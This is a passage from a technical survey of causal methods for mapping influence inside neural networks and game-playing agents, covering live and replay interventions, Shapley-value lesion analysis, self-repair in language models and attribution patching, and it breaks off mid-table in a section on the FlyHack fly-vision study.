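Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a simple explanation of how a small language model repeats phrases from earlier in a text. In that explanation, the behavior depends on a few short paths into two attention heads. When only those paths received the real text, they accounted for 28.2 percent of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding more paths raised the share to 48.6 percent. A graph of the most obvious direct connections can therefore leave out much of what even a two-layer model does.

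### When a one-step effect is direct

When every connection takes one time step, a one-step window finds direct edges without holding any units in place, because at the start only J differs from the baseline. This reasoning requires a complete set of units, since influence is direct only relative to a particular list of units. In the paddle controller, $d$ reaches $u$ only through $m$. If the experimenter left $m$ out of the graph, holding the other recorded units at baseline would not block that route, and the edge from $d$ to $u$ would appear direct. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a similar case, where an effect is direct with respect to one intermediate variable but passes through another. *Interpretability in the Wild* held only attention heads in place, so influence that passed through other components in between counted as direct.

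For an agent, the list has to include everything that carries information to the next step. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer, carries two numbers per unit, its output and a separate cell value, so recording only the outputs misses half of its memory. An agent that receives the last four screens also carries information in those screens. One way to check the list is to look for two moments when all recorded units and inputs are the same but the next values differ. In a deterministic agent, this can happen only if a unit is missing from the list. The time step must also be short enough to separate direct from indirect effects. Wang and Kording used a short window for this reason and still found indirect effects on the 6502.

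### Live runs and replay runs

Influence through the game is a kind of indirect influence that no list of the agent's own units can capture. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished online draft, gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The light activates the agent's visual units, so the units that chose the action have influenced the visual units, although the network has no connection from the first group to the second.

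The experimenter can separate influence through the game from direct and indirect influence by running each intervention twice. In the live run, the game responds to the agent's changed actions. In the replay run, the experimenter feeds the agent the screens from the baseline run, whatever actions the agent takes.

Take an agent whose paddle starts in row 4. Unit J determines how many rows the paddle moves, so the next screen shows it in row $p = 4 + J$. The agent also carries J's value to the next step in a memory unit, $m = J$. Another unit then computes $K = m \times p$. Recurrent layers often contain such multiplications, which let one unit switch another on or off. J is 1 in the baseline run, and the experimenter sets it to 3:

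| Run | Memory $m$ | Paddle row $p$ | $K = m \times p$ | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Live | 3 | 7 | 21 | 16 |
| Replay | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Baseline memory, screen from the live run | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The live run measures a total effect of 16. The replay run measures an effect of 10 from influence that stays inside the agent. In the last run, the experimenter leaves J alone but shows the agent the screen from the altered game, which measures an effect of 2 from the game route by itself.

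The separate effects of 10 and 2 add up to only 12. The remaining 4 appears because $m$ and $p$ both rise by 2 and K multiplies them. Subtracting the replay effect from the live effect gives 6, which counts the extra 4 as influence through the game. But if the experimenter starts from the run with baseline memory, restoring the altered memory raises K from 7 to 21, so the internal route seems to contribute 14. Both divisions are valid, because the extra 4 requires both routes. If K were $m + p$, the live effect would be 4 and each route would contribute 2.

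The routes can also cancel. If K were $p - m$, it would be 4 in both the baseline and live runs, because the agent would subtract its own movement from what it sees. In the replay run, K would fall to 2. An experimenter who used only live runs would miss this influence of J on K.

Replay runs are better for mapping the agent's internal data flow, and live runs for predicting what it will do in the game. But a replay run can put the agent in a situation that never occurs in play. In the example, its memory indicates a move of three rows while the screen shows a move of one. The mismatch may grow with every step, so results from long replay runs are as suspect as those from other abnormal states. Some agents also receive their own previous action or reward as input. The experimenter has to replay these inputs too, or the measured effect will include some influence through the game.

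### Memory inside the agent and memory in the game

Déletang and colleagues built a simulator that makes these comparisons easy. It stores each run as a trace, which lists the random seed, the internal states, and the observation and action at each step. The run is deterministic given the seed, so the simulator can rewind the trace to any step and run it forward again. The experimenter can also edit the trace, for example by changing the seed at the first step to produce a different run, or changing the state at step 2 to produce a branch that shares its beginning with the original. Overwriting the observation at every later step with the recorded one would turn the branch into a replay run, but the published experiments changed only the games and the agents' behavior.

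Their maze experiment used live runs, in which a push to the opposite wall misled the agent without internal memory. They pushed the agents after three steps and estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs per case. Without a push, both agents walked on the side that matched the cue at least 98 percent of the time, so in a recording, both might appear to use their position as memory.

The recurrent agent's success after the push shows that it didn't need its position to preserve the cue. The agent without internal memory was right at most 11 percent of the time, because its new position indicated the opposite cue. An agent that had only lost the information would be right about half the time. In Pearl's terms, the push tests for a controlled direct effect of the cue on the final turn, with the agent's position held at a chosen value.

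Déletang and colleagues had to guess that the agent's position held the information about the cue before they could design the push. A replay run would not require such a guess. The experimenter could change the agent's activations when the agent sees the cue and then replay the recorded screens. An agent without internal memory computes its activations anew from each screen, so the change would disappear at the next step. In a recurrent agent, any difference that lasts until the final turn must have passed through the activations carried from step to step. Such a difference would show that the agent can carry the information internally, but the experimenter would still need a live run to find out whether the agent relies on this in ordinary play.

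Déletang and colleagues also measured influence along a single route through the game. In this experiment, a room contains a key and a door that is open or closed, with a reward behind it. One agent picks up the key with probability 0.998 when the door is closed and 0.513 when it is open. Another agent, trained only with closed doors, picks up the key almost every time. To estimate how the door affects the reward by way of the key, the experimenters combined the results of two interventions:

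$$f(d) = \sum_g P(R = 1 \mid do(G = g))\, P(G = g \mid do(D = d))$$

$D$ is the state of the door, $G$ is whether the agent gets the key, and $R = 1$ means it collects the reward. For the first agent, $f$ is 0.978 with a closed door and 0.744 with an open one, a difference of 0.234. For the second agent, the difference is 0.001, because the door hardly affects whether that agent gets the key.

The comparison shows that only the first agent's key-collecting depends on the door, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. When the experimenters prevented the first agent from taking the key, it collected the reward with probability 0.497, presumably because the door was open in about half of the runs. The agent needs the key only when the door is closed, so Pearl's natural indirect effect would be close to zero with an open door as the baseline and nearly 0.5 in size with a closed one.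 The chained estimate of 0.234 is roughly the average of these two values.

### Tracing influence back through the game

Live and replay runs show the effects of a chosen cause. To find the causes of a chosen effect, researchers can use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each earlier unit would change a later one. A single backward pass through a network computes them all. But an ordinary game program isn't differentiable, so the calculation can't continue back past the screen into the game.

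*Saliency as causality*, an unsigned draft, proposes replacing the game with a neural network that imitates it. The draft calls information that an agent leaves in the game "external memory", and argues that examining only the agent's network misses it. The draft appears to belong to the same project as *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues that Lee Sharkey presented.

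The researchers placed a trained agent, with its weights fixed, inside a larger network that learned to generate realistic sequences of the platform game CoinRun. Gradients could then pass backward from an action through the agent, the imitated game and the agent's earlier actions. In one example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at step 20. Using the gradients, the researchers attributed the jump partly to the buzzsaw on the screen and partly to a buzzsaw-sensitive direction in the activations the agent carries between steps.

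To test this interpretation, the researchers replaced movement along the buzzsaw direction with movement along a direction that represents boxes, which are safe to land on. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but it has only a note to add the statistics, so the result is promising but lacks published evidence.

The draft acknowledges that the method has limits. The researchers removed the game's backgrounds to make it easier to imitate. The imitation sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin, when the game should have ended. Another game, CaveFlyer, looked too complex for a model of that size. The simulations included only the agent's most likely action at each step, so they left out its less common behavior.

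The gradients also describe influence in the imitation, which may differ from influence in the real game. They measure the effects of small changes, which usually don't alter which button the agent presses. An experimenter could use the gradients to find likely edges and then test them with live runs in the original game.

### How pathways interact

The extra 4 in the paddle example belongs to neither route alone. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a method that divides such effects among the paths so that they always add up. Instead of making one large change, it moves the input gradually from a reference input to the actual one and adds up the influence that each path transmits along the way:

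$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\,\frac{\partial A_0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

$A_0$ to $A_L$ are the activations along path $p$, from the input to the output, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual one. In the paddle example, as J rises from 1 to 3, the internal route contributes 12 and the game route 4, for a total of 16. The method divides the extra 4 equally between the two routes.

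Liu and colleagues compare their method with path patching on a small network that computes $d = a + b - c$, where $c = ab$. With inputs $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ and a reference input of zero, the output is 1. Patching can measure a path's effect by removing it from the full network or by keeping it and removing all the others:

| Path | Path contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
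|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a \to c \to d$ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| $b \to d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Only the path contributions add up to the output. They show that input $a$ has a positive influence along one path and an equal negative influence along another, for a net contribution of zero. Setting $a$ to zero still changes the output from 1 to 2, so a graph based on interventions would correctly include an edge from $a$ to $d$.

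In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for that digit. The neuron influenced the score along 16,384 paths, many of them strong, but their positive and negative contributions nearly canceled out. Across the neurons of that layer, they found about three times as much cancellation when they counted individual paths as when they counted only each neuron's outgoing edges. A weak total effect in a sweep may therefore be the sum of strong effects along several paths that nearly cancel out.

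The main definition is equivalent to "influence paths", which other researchers published in 2020. Liu and colleagues add a way to combine paths into larger groups while keeping the sum exact, and a search that finds the strongest paths without listing all of them. They tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but not on agents. It should work for a recurrent agent in a replay run, because the unrolled network has no loops. Applying it to a live run would require a differentiable game. The contributions also depend on the reference input, and a natural choice for an image, such as a black screen, may be meaningless to an agent in the middle of a game.

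### Signs of error

Some patterns in the results suggest that an edge doesn't mean what it seems to:

| Sign | Likely explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The edge appears in live runs but not in replay runs | The influence passes through the game | Give the agent its baseline memory and the screens from the live run |
| The edge appears in replay runs but not in live runs | The game route cancels the internal one, or the replayed screens create an abnormal state | Try smaller changes to J and other moments of play |
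| The edge appears only with a long window | The influence is indirect, or the connection is slow | Hold the units in between at their baseline values |
| Unrelated parts of the game all change after the same moment | The random numbers no longer match | Compare the state of the random number generator in both runs |

The timing of K's change in a live run can help identify the route. The game can't transmit any influence until the agent's action differs from the baseline and the result appears on a screen. If K changes before then, the influence must be internal. If K changes later, the influence could have taken either route, and a replay run is necessary to tell which.

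An intervention can change which random number each later event receives, as it did when a new enemy appeared. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows how this creates a false edge in a simulated epidemic. The program draws one number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected and, if so, another for the incubation period, before drawing a number for person 2. Suppose the second number is 0.3, the third is 0.8, and person 2 becomes infected if their number is below 0.5. Without a vaccine, person 1 becomes infected and uses the second number, so person 2 gets 0.8 and stays healthy. If a vaccine protects person 1, person 2 gets 0.3 and becomes infected. Vaccinating person 1 therefore appears to infect person 2, although the model contains no such influence.

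After the first mismatch, the two runs soon differ almost as much as runs with different seeds. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes how quickly this happens in disease simulations.

Giving each part of the program its own generator reduces the problem but doesn't always solve it. If one enemy disappears from a game, the remaining enemies may still receive numbers that would have gone to one another. Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "enemy 3, frame 200", so that other events can't affect it. The experimenter must still decide which events count as the same. If a different enemy now occupies the third position, "enemy 3" could refer to the position or the enemy, and the choice affects what the comparison means.

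This remedy requires access to the program's source code. A game such as *Entombed* keeps its random number in the console's RAM, and an action that changes how often the program updates that number influences what happens later. This edge is a true part of the game's data flow, but it is not evidence of how the agent works. A replay run excludes it because the screens stay the same, though the experimenter still has to match any random numbers that the agent itself uses.

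## Changing several units together when they back each other up

A single-unit sweep can miss an edge when another unit has the same effect. Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle up if unit A or unit B is active, and both are active whenever the ball is high. Lesioning either unit alone has no effect because the other still moves the paddle up, so the sweep would show no edge from either unit to the action. Lesioning both stops the upward movement, which shows that together they control it.

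A different agent might move the paddle only if A and B are both active. If 1 means that the paddle moves and 0 that it doesn't, the two agents compare as follows:

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither works | 0 | 0 |
| Only A works | 1 | 0 |
| Only B works | 1 | 0 |
| Both work | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of lesioning A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of lesioning B alone | 0 | 1 |
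| Cost of lesioning both | 1 | 1 |

The costs of the two separate lesions add up to 0 when either unit is enough and to 2 when both are necessary, but losing both units costs 1 in each case. The interaction between A and B measures this mismatch:

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A, B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v$ is the outcome when only the listed units work. The interaction is −1 when either unit alone is enough, which indicates redundancy, and +1 when both are necessary, which indicates synergy. It is 0 when each unit adds the same amount whether or not the other works.

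Intervening at other moments of play reveals the missing edges only if A and B are sometimes active separately. The backup can also be part of the game state, such as the agent's position. Déletang and colleagues' recurrent maze agent kept a cue in its activations, and in undisturbed play its position also matched that cue. To test whether its position could have replaced a lost memory, an experimenter would have to erase the memory both with and without pushing the agent to the opposite wall.

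### Shapley values and how to estimate them

Lloyd Shapley worked out in the 1950s how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, and the same calculation can divide an outcome among units. Start with every unit lesioned, restore the units one at a time in some order, and record how much the outcome changes each time. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

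$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(R)) \right]$$

There are $n$ units, $R$ is an order, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units restored before unit $i$.

If either A or B is enough to move the paddle, whichever unit is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, the average over both orders. If both units are necessary, the one added second contributes 1, and the values are again 1/2 each. Shapley values are therefore nonzero for units that single lesions miss, but only the interaction shows whether A and B replace or require each other.

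The Shapley value is the only way of dividing an outcome that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the whole outcome.
- Units that contribute equally to every group have equal values.
- A unit that never adds anything has a value of zero.
- If the outcome is the sum of two scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two scores.

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, turned this into a method for lesion experiments, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They tested it on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a real one. The procedure for an agent is:

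1. Choose the units, a way of lesioning them and an outcome to measure.
2. Draw a random order of the units.
3. Lesion every unit and measure the outcome.
4. Restore the units in that order, measuring the outcome after each one.
5. Credit each unit with the change that followed its return.
6. Repeat with more random orders and average each unit's credits.

Random orders are necessary because $n$ units have $2^n$ combinations of lesions. Testing them all is feasible for 19 units, which have 524,288 combinations, but not for 51, which have about 2.3 quadrillion. Sampling gives the right answer on average, and its precision depends on how much a unit's credits vary. When either A or B is enough, A's credits are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is 0.5. After 1,000 random orders, the standard error is 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016.

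### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single lesions with this method on a network that plays Space Invaders, where the player shoots descending aliens and avoids their shots. They evolved the network with an algorithm called NEAT to get a small one without designing it by hand. NEAT mutates and recombines networks, changing weights and adding or removing neurons and connections, and keeps the best players. A separate network compressed each screen into six numbers. The evolved network received the numbers for two screens at a time, so it had 12 inputs. It also had one hidden neuron, six outputs (one for each action) and 51 connections.

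The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human. With noise as input it scored 175, and with its weights shuffled it scored 129. So it had learned something about the game, but it played badly.

Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time, blocking a connection's signal or cutting all of a neuron's connections. Each lesioned network played 512 sets of 16 games. The inputs have negative numbers and the outputs start at 0. Lesioning input −1 or −9 reduced the score most, while lesioning output 4 or input −5 improved it. The most damaging connection to lesion was the one from output 0 to itself. But lesioning output 0 entirely, which cuts that connection and 10 others, had almost no effect.

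They then sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Output 0 now ranked as the most important neuron, and its self-connection as the most important connection. Input −4 had a negative value, meaning that its presence lowered the score on average, because of its connection to output 0. Single lesions had not revealed that connection's role because cutting it alone made no notable difference.

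The network's activity explained the paradox. Output 0 is the action of doing nothing. Input −4 excites it, and the self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, output 0 overpowers the other actions and the agent freezes:

| Working connections | Behavior | Simplified outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Plays normally | 1 |
| Only −4 to 0 | Mostly does nothing | 0 |
| Only the self-connection | Plays normally | 1 |
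| Neither | Plays normally | 1 |

With these simplified outcomes, the self-connection has a Shapley value of 1/2, the connection from input −4 has a value of −1/2, and their interaction is +1. The signs match the ones Fakhar and Hilgetag measured. When a second lesion restores what the first one disrupted, neuroscientists call it a Sprague effect, which they first described in cats.

To find other such pairs, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated the interaction between every two connections, averaged over the state of the rest of the network:

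$$I_{ij} = \gamma_{(ij)} - \gamma_{i,\bar{j}} - \gamma_{\bar{i},j}$$

$\gamma_{(ij)}$ is the Shapley value of the pair treated as one unit, and a bar marks the connection that stays lesioned while Fakhar and Hilgetag calculate the other's value. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, so they used 100 orders instead of 1,000 to save time. The two connections into output 0 had the strongest synergy. A few other pairs were strongly redundant, and most interactions were tiny. Several more pairs showed a Sprague effect, but the number depends on a cutoff of two standard deviations, which they admit was arbitrary.

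They measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons. The lesions that changed these correlations most also reduced the score most, but the size of the change had no relation to the Shapley values. If they had used only single lesions, this check would have misled them by seeming to confirm the single-lesion ranking. Both measurements came from the same single lesions, so neither could show what happens when two connections fail together.

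The explanation is convincing for the two connections because it follows from the network's wiring and recorded activity and doesn't depend on an average. It is less complete for output 0, because lesioning that neuron always removes both connections together, which is harmless. The pair therefore can't explain why the neuron has the highest Shapley value, which must come from combinations with other lesions. The network is also tiny, and the arrangement is wasteful, since evolution added an inhibitory connection when it could have removed the disruptive input. Fakhar and Hilgetag leave open how common such arrangements are in larger networks.

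### From contributions to edges

Output 0's Shapley value measures how much the neuron contributes to the agent's score. It doesn't identify which other neurons Output 0 influences, so it isn't an edge in the data-flow graph. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge this and suggest repeating the analysis for each neuron, with that neuron's activity as the outcome instead of the score.

For example, suppose unit K is active if A or B is active. If the outcome is K's activity, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2. The graph then has two edges into K, each with a strength of 1/2, whereas a single-unit sweep would have drawn none.

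*A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* describes this calculation for simulations of the human brain. For each region, the researchers lesioned combinations of the other regions and recorded how that region's activity changed. They used about 7 billion combinations to map how strongly every region influences every other.

The map separates influence between physically connected regions, which the paper calls direct, from influence between unconnected ones. This use of "direct" is looser than Pearl's, because some of the influence between two connected regions may pass through others. An experimenter would still need path patching to recover the direct edges in an agent's graph.

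The strengths are essential in a recurrent network. ICNS Hamburg's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a recorded talk by Fakhar, describes an experiment on an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the output weights. Most pairs of nodes were not directly connected, but every node could influence the others through intermediate nodes. An unweighted graph of these influences would convey almost nothing because it would have an edge between almost every pair of nodes.

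This is likely whenever the experimenter lets a change spread for long enough. If each of 500 units connects to ten others, a change in one unit can reach 10 units after one step, 100 after two and potentially the whole network after three. A one-step window keeps the graph sparse, but it captures only the first step of an influence that may take many steps.

The wiring could not have supplied the missing strengths either. *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022) reports that the influence of one node on another was largely independent of the connections between them in a well-tuned network, but followed those connections in a badly tuned one. If trained agents resemble the well-tuned network, their weights will be a poor guide to influence over several steps.

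*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) calculated units' contributions at each moment in time and found that a unit's activity can also be a poor guide to its causal contribution, because later connections transform the signal. A unit with an activation of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 adds 1 to its target, while a unit with an activation of 1 and a weight of 5 adds 5.

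### Larger networks

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to networks that classify handwritten digits, generate faces and produce text. They also extended it to outcomes made up of many numbers, such as the pixels of an image, by using the same lesions to calculate a separate Shapley value for each number. In an agent, this could show how each unit in one layer contributes to every unit in the next without new runs for each target.

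Their digit classifiers suggest that training affects how much backup a network has. In networks with 200 neurons in the hidden layer, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from over 90 percent to chance when training had penalized large weights. Without the penalty, removing them reduced accuracy only to 50 percent, because the remaining neurons could compensate for more of the loss. In unpenalized networks with about 50 hidden neurons, a neuron's average weight size barely correlated with its Shapley value.

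The text model was Mixtral 8x7B, which has 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight subnetworks called experts, and the model uses two of them for each word or word fragment. Dixit and colleagues treated the 256 experts as units and sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Removing one expert in the first layer reduced average accuracy, normally 87.8 percent, by 16 percent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

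Dixit and colleagues also tested the model on school math problems, of which it normally solves about 65 percent. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic reduced its accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing a single high-contributing expert. Removing the 40 that contributed most reduced its accuracy to zero. They suggest that some of the 70 are redundant, but removing experts that do nothing for these problems would also have little effect on accuracy. They didn't measure interactions between experts, which could distinguish the two explanations.

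The face generator showed a different kind of compensation. After Dixit and colleagues removed the filters that produce teeth, it generated people smiling with their mouths closed. When they removed the filters for eyes as well, it produced a dark shape around the eyes. An agent might similarly switch to another workable move after a lesion, and its score would barely fall even though its behavior had changed. Recording its actions as well as its score would reveal the switch.

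### Self-repair in language models

In the paddle example, A and B are both active all the time. A backup can also stay inactive until the main unit fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* found attention heads like this in GPT-2. They take over naming the right person when the heads that normally do so are lesioned. The paper attributed this to dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

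McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared the layer's direct effect on the answer with its total effect. When they replaced a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

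Much of this response came from some late layers that normally reduce the model's confidence in its leading answer. They reduced it less when an earlier layer stopped supporting that answer, which is different from a backup taking over. Suppose an early layer adds 10 to an answer's score and a later layer cancels 70 percent of whatever it receives, so the answer normally gets 3. Removing the early layer also removes the cancellation of 7, so the score falls by only 3, although no other layer has replaced the early layer's contribution. In the 23rd of the model's 32 layers, almost all of the compensation was of this kind.

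Comparing direct and total effects is an easy way to find backups that are normally inactive. If B takes over only when A fails, holding B at its baseline value while lesioning A prevents the takeover and reveals A's effect on K. This doesn't work if A and B are always active together, because B's baseline value is enough to keep K active. In that case, the experimenter has to change both.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, offer a test that covers both cases. They show that for any unit,

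$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

The noising effect is the loss from putting a unit's altered value into the original run, and the denoising effect is the gain from putting its original value into the altered run. The noising effect minus the denoising effect gives the interaction between the unit and everything that bypasses it. If either A or B is enough on its own, and neither is active in the altered run, noising A has an effect of 0, denoising it has an effect of 1, and the interaction is −1. After one original and one altered run, the test takes two more runs per unit. It shows that A has a backup, but not which unit it is.

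In GPT-2, the backup heads scored low on noising because of negative interactions. When heads were ranked by denoising instead, those that matter only in combination with others scored near zero. On the sentences about two people, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.51 in the smallest GPT-2 when the altered sentences used unrelated names, and 0.15 in the next larger version. On a grammar task where the two sentences differed by one word, it was 0.996.

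Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this by proving an upper bound on the interaction that shrinks as the original and altered activations become more similar. An experimenter who moves the ball in Pong only slightly will therefore measure nearly additive effects, but may miss backups that respond only to large changes.

They also found that replacing the activations of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 reduced its preference for the right name by 3.68, less than replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task. This parallels the Space Invaders paradox, in which lesioning all of output 0 did less harm than cutting its self-connection.

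### Averaging over damaged networks

Shapley values depend mostly on networks with units missing, which never exist during play. A unit is equally likely to come at any place in a random order, so on average half of the other units are missing. With n units, the case where all the others are working gets only 1/n of the weight, which is about 2 percent for the 51 connections of the Space Invaders network and 0.4 percent for Mixtral's 256 experts.

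This matters most when a backup is normally inactive. Suppose all the information that reaches K in ordinary play comes from A, and B takes over only after A fails. A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2, but a graph with two equal edges would describe what the agent could do after damage better than what it does in ordinary play. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whether the layer that normally has the effect is responsible for it, or the layers that compensate for its loss.

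The objection is weaker if the experimenter wants to know about the effects of damage. Someone who wants to remove a behavior from an agent, for instance, needs to know about B, because lesioning A would not be enough. For a graph of ordinary play, the experimenter can use Shapley values to find units worth examining and then check which of them are active in the baseline run. Fakhar and Hilgetag did roughly this when they traced the two connections into output 0.

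Another option is to lesion at most two units at a time, which keeps each lesioned network close to the intact one. For the Space Invaders network, this would mean lesioning each of the 51 connections alone and each of the 1,275 pairs, for a total of 1,326 lesioned networks instead of tens of thousands. It would have found the interaction between the two connections into output 0. It would miss a group of three units in which any one can replace the other two, because lesioning only two of them would have no effect.

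In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tested how well paired interventions reveal interactions between units, using an artificial system with known redundant and synergistic units. A model learned to predict the effects of untested interventions from the results of single and paired ones. As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The model identified redundant units well but did not reliably identify synergistic ones, even with many paired tests.

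## Estimating the graph with fewer runs

A full sweep of a large network can take millions of runs, most of which would show little or no effect. For large language models, a full sweep is infeasible. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in one 70-billion-parameter model processing a text of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). Researchers therefore estimate the effects first and run real interventions only on the units that seem to matter.

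### Attribution patching

Let $M$ be the outcome of interest, such as the activation of unit K or the difference between the values an agent assigns to moving left and right. A unit has activation $a$ in the baseline run and $\tilde a$ after the replacement. If the change is small, $M$ stays close to its tangent line, so

$$M(\tilde a) - M(a) \approx (\tilde a - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

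If the gradient is 0.5 and the replacement raises the activation by 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.1. This calculation, called attribution patching, needs no intervention. A run on the original situation gives every $a$, a run on the altered situation gives every $\tilde a$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Those three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every unit on $M$, however many units there are.

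To estimate the importance of an edge from J to K, the experimenter multiplies the change in J by the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input that K receives from J. This method takes a small, fixed number of passes instead of one run per edge (*Beyond Patching*, 2026).

How many runs attribution patching saves depends on the number of outcomes. Each backward pass estimates every unit's influence on one outcome, so mapping all pairs in a 500-unit network takes 500 passes, as many as a sweep with one replacement value. The method therefore helps most when there are few outcomes, such as the agent's possible actions, or many replacement values, because the same gradients work for all of them. Gradients can't pass through the game unless it is differentiable, so the method normally estimates the results of replay runs.

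### Saturation and cancellation

The tangent line can give a badly wrong estimate when the change is large. Many recurrent units use the function tanh, which is nearly flat for inputs far from zero. Suppose K = tanh($x$) and an intervention moves $x$ from 3 to −3. K falls from 0.995 to −0.995, a change of −1.99. But the slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimate is −6 × 0.0099, or about −0.06, which would make a strong edge look negligible. If the slope is exactly zero, as Maier and colleagues found in their differentiable Atari console, the estimate is zero for every replacement value.

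The estimate can also be too large. Moving $x$ from 0 to 3 raises K by 0.995, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated edge effects with the results of real patching and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. The estimates were typically about twice as large as the real effects.

Kramár and colleagues describe another way to miss a strong unit, which occurs when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is only 0.1. To find such units, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect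 stops the two effects from cancelling.

For saturated attention heads, Kramár and colleagues compute the first nonlinear step exactly and use gradients only for the later steps. The same approach would work for tanh. The experimenter would compute the change of −1.99 in K and multiply it by the gradient of $M$ with respect to K.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead corrects for the curvature of $M$, which takes one more calculation per unit. The correction removes most of the error when the curve bends gently. But in the tanh example, it only improves the estimate from −0.06 to −0.41, because the curvature at 3 is also small.

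### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the way:

$$M(\tilde a) - M(a) = (\tilde a - a)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a + \alpha(\tilde a - a)}\, d\alpha$$

For a single unit this is exact, and a few points are usually enough to approximate the integral. At five evenly spaced points between 3 and −3, the slopes of tanh are 0.03, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and 0.03. They average about 0.335, which gives an estimate of −2.01.

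Five points need five forward and five backward passes, which is still little computation. But each unit would need its own path, so the number of passes would again grow with the number of units. The usual version avoids this by moving the whole input gradually from one situation to the other and using the same gradients for every unit. All the units then change together, so the average slope for J no longer describes a change in J alone. The intermediate inputs can also be unnatural. For example, the screen halfway between two Pong screens has two faint balls.

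The accuracy of attribution patching depends on the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects fell in almost the same order as the effects measured by real patching, with a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the type of altered input with the largest positive estimated effect had a negative real effect.

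### FlyHack: estimates against 604 tested connections

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared both kinds of estimate with a complete set of interventions on flyvis, a recurrent network that models the fruit fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons. Its wiring comes from the connectome, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in film clips. All the connections from one cell type to another share a strength factor, so the 1.5 million connections fall into 604 classes. The network has 50 trained versions with the same wiring.

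Dhawan tested every connection class in ten of the 50 models, using two moving patterns and four replacement rules, and repeated every test three times, for a total of about 145,000 interventions. Dhawan measured the effect of a connection class as the share of the model's motion response that disappeared.

| Rule | What replaces the connection's current |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing |
| Same-stimulus mean | Its average during the clip being tested |
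| Held-out mean | Its average over six other clips, with motion in three other directions |
| Counterfactual | Its current, frame by frame, during the other pattern |

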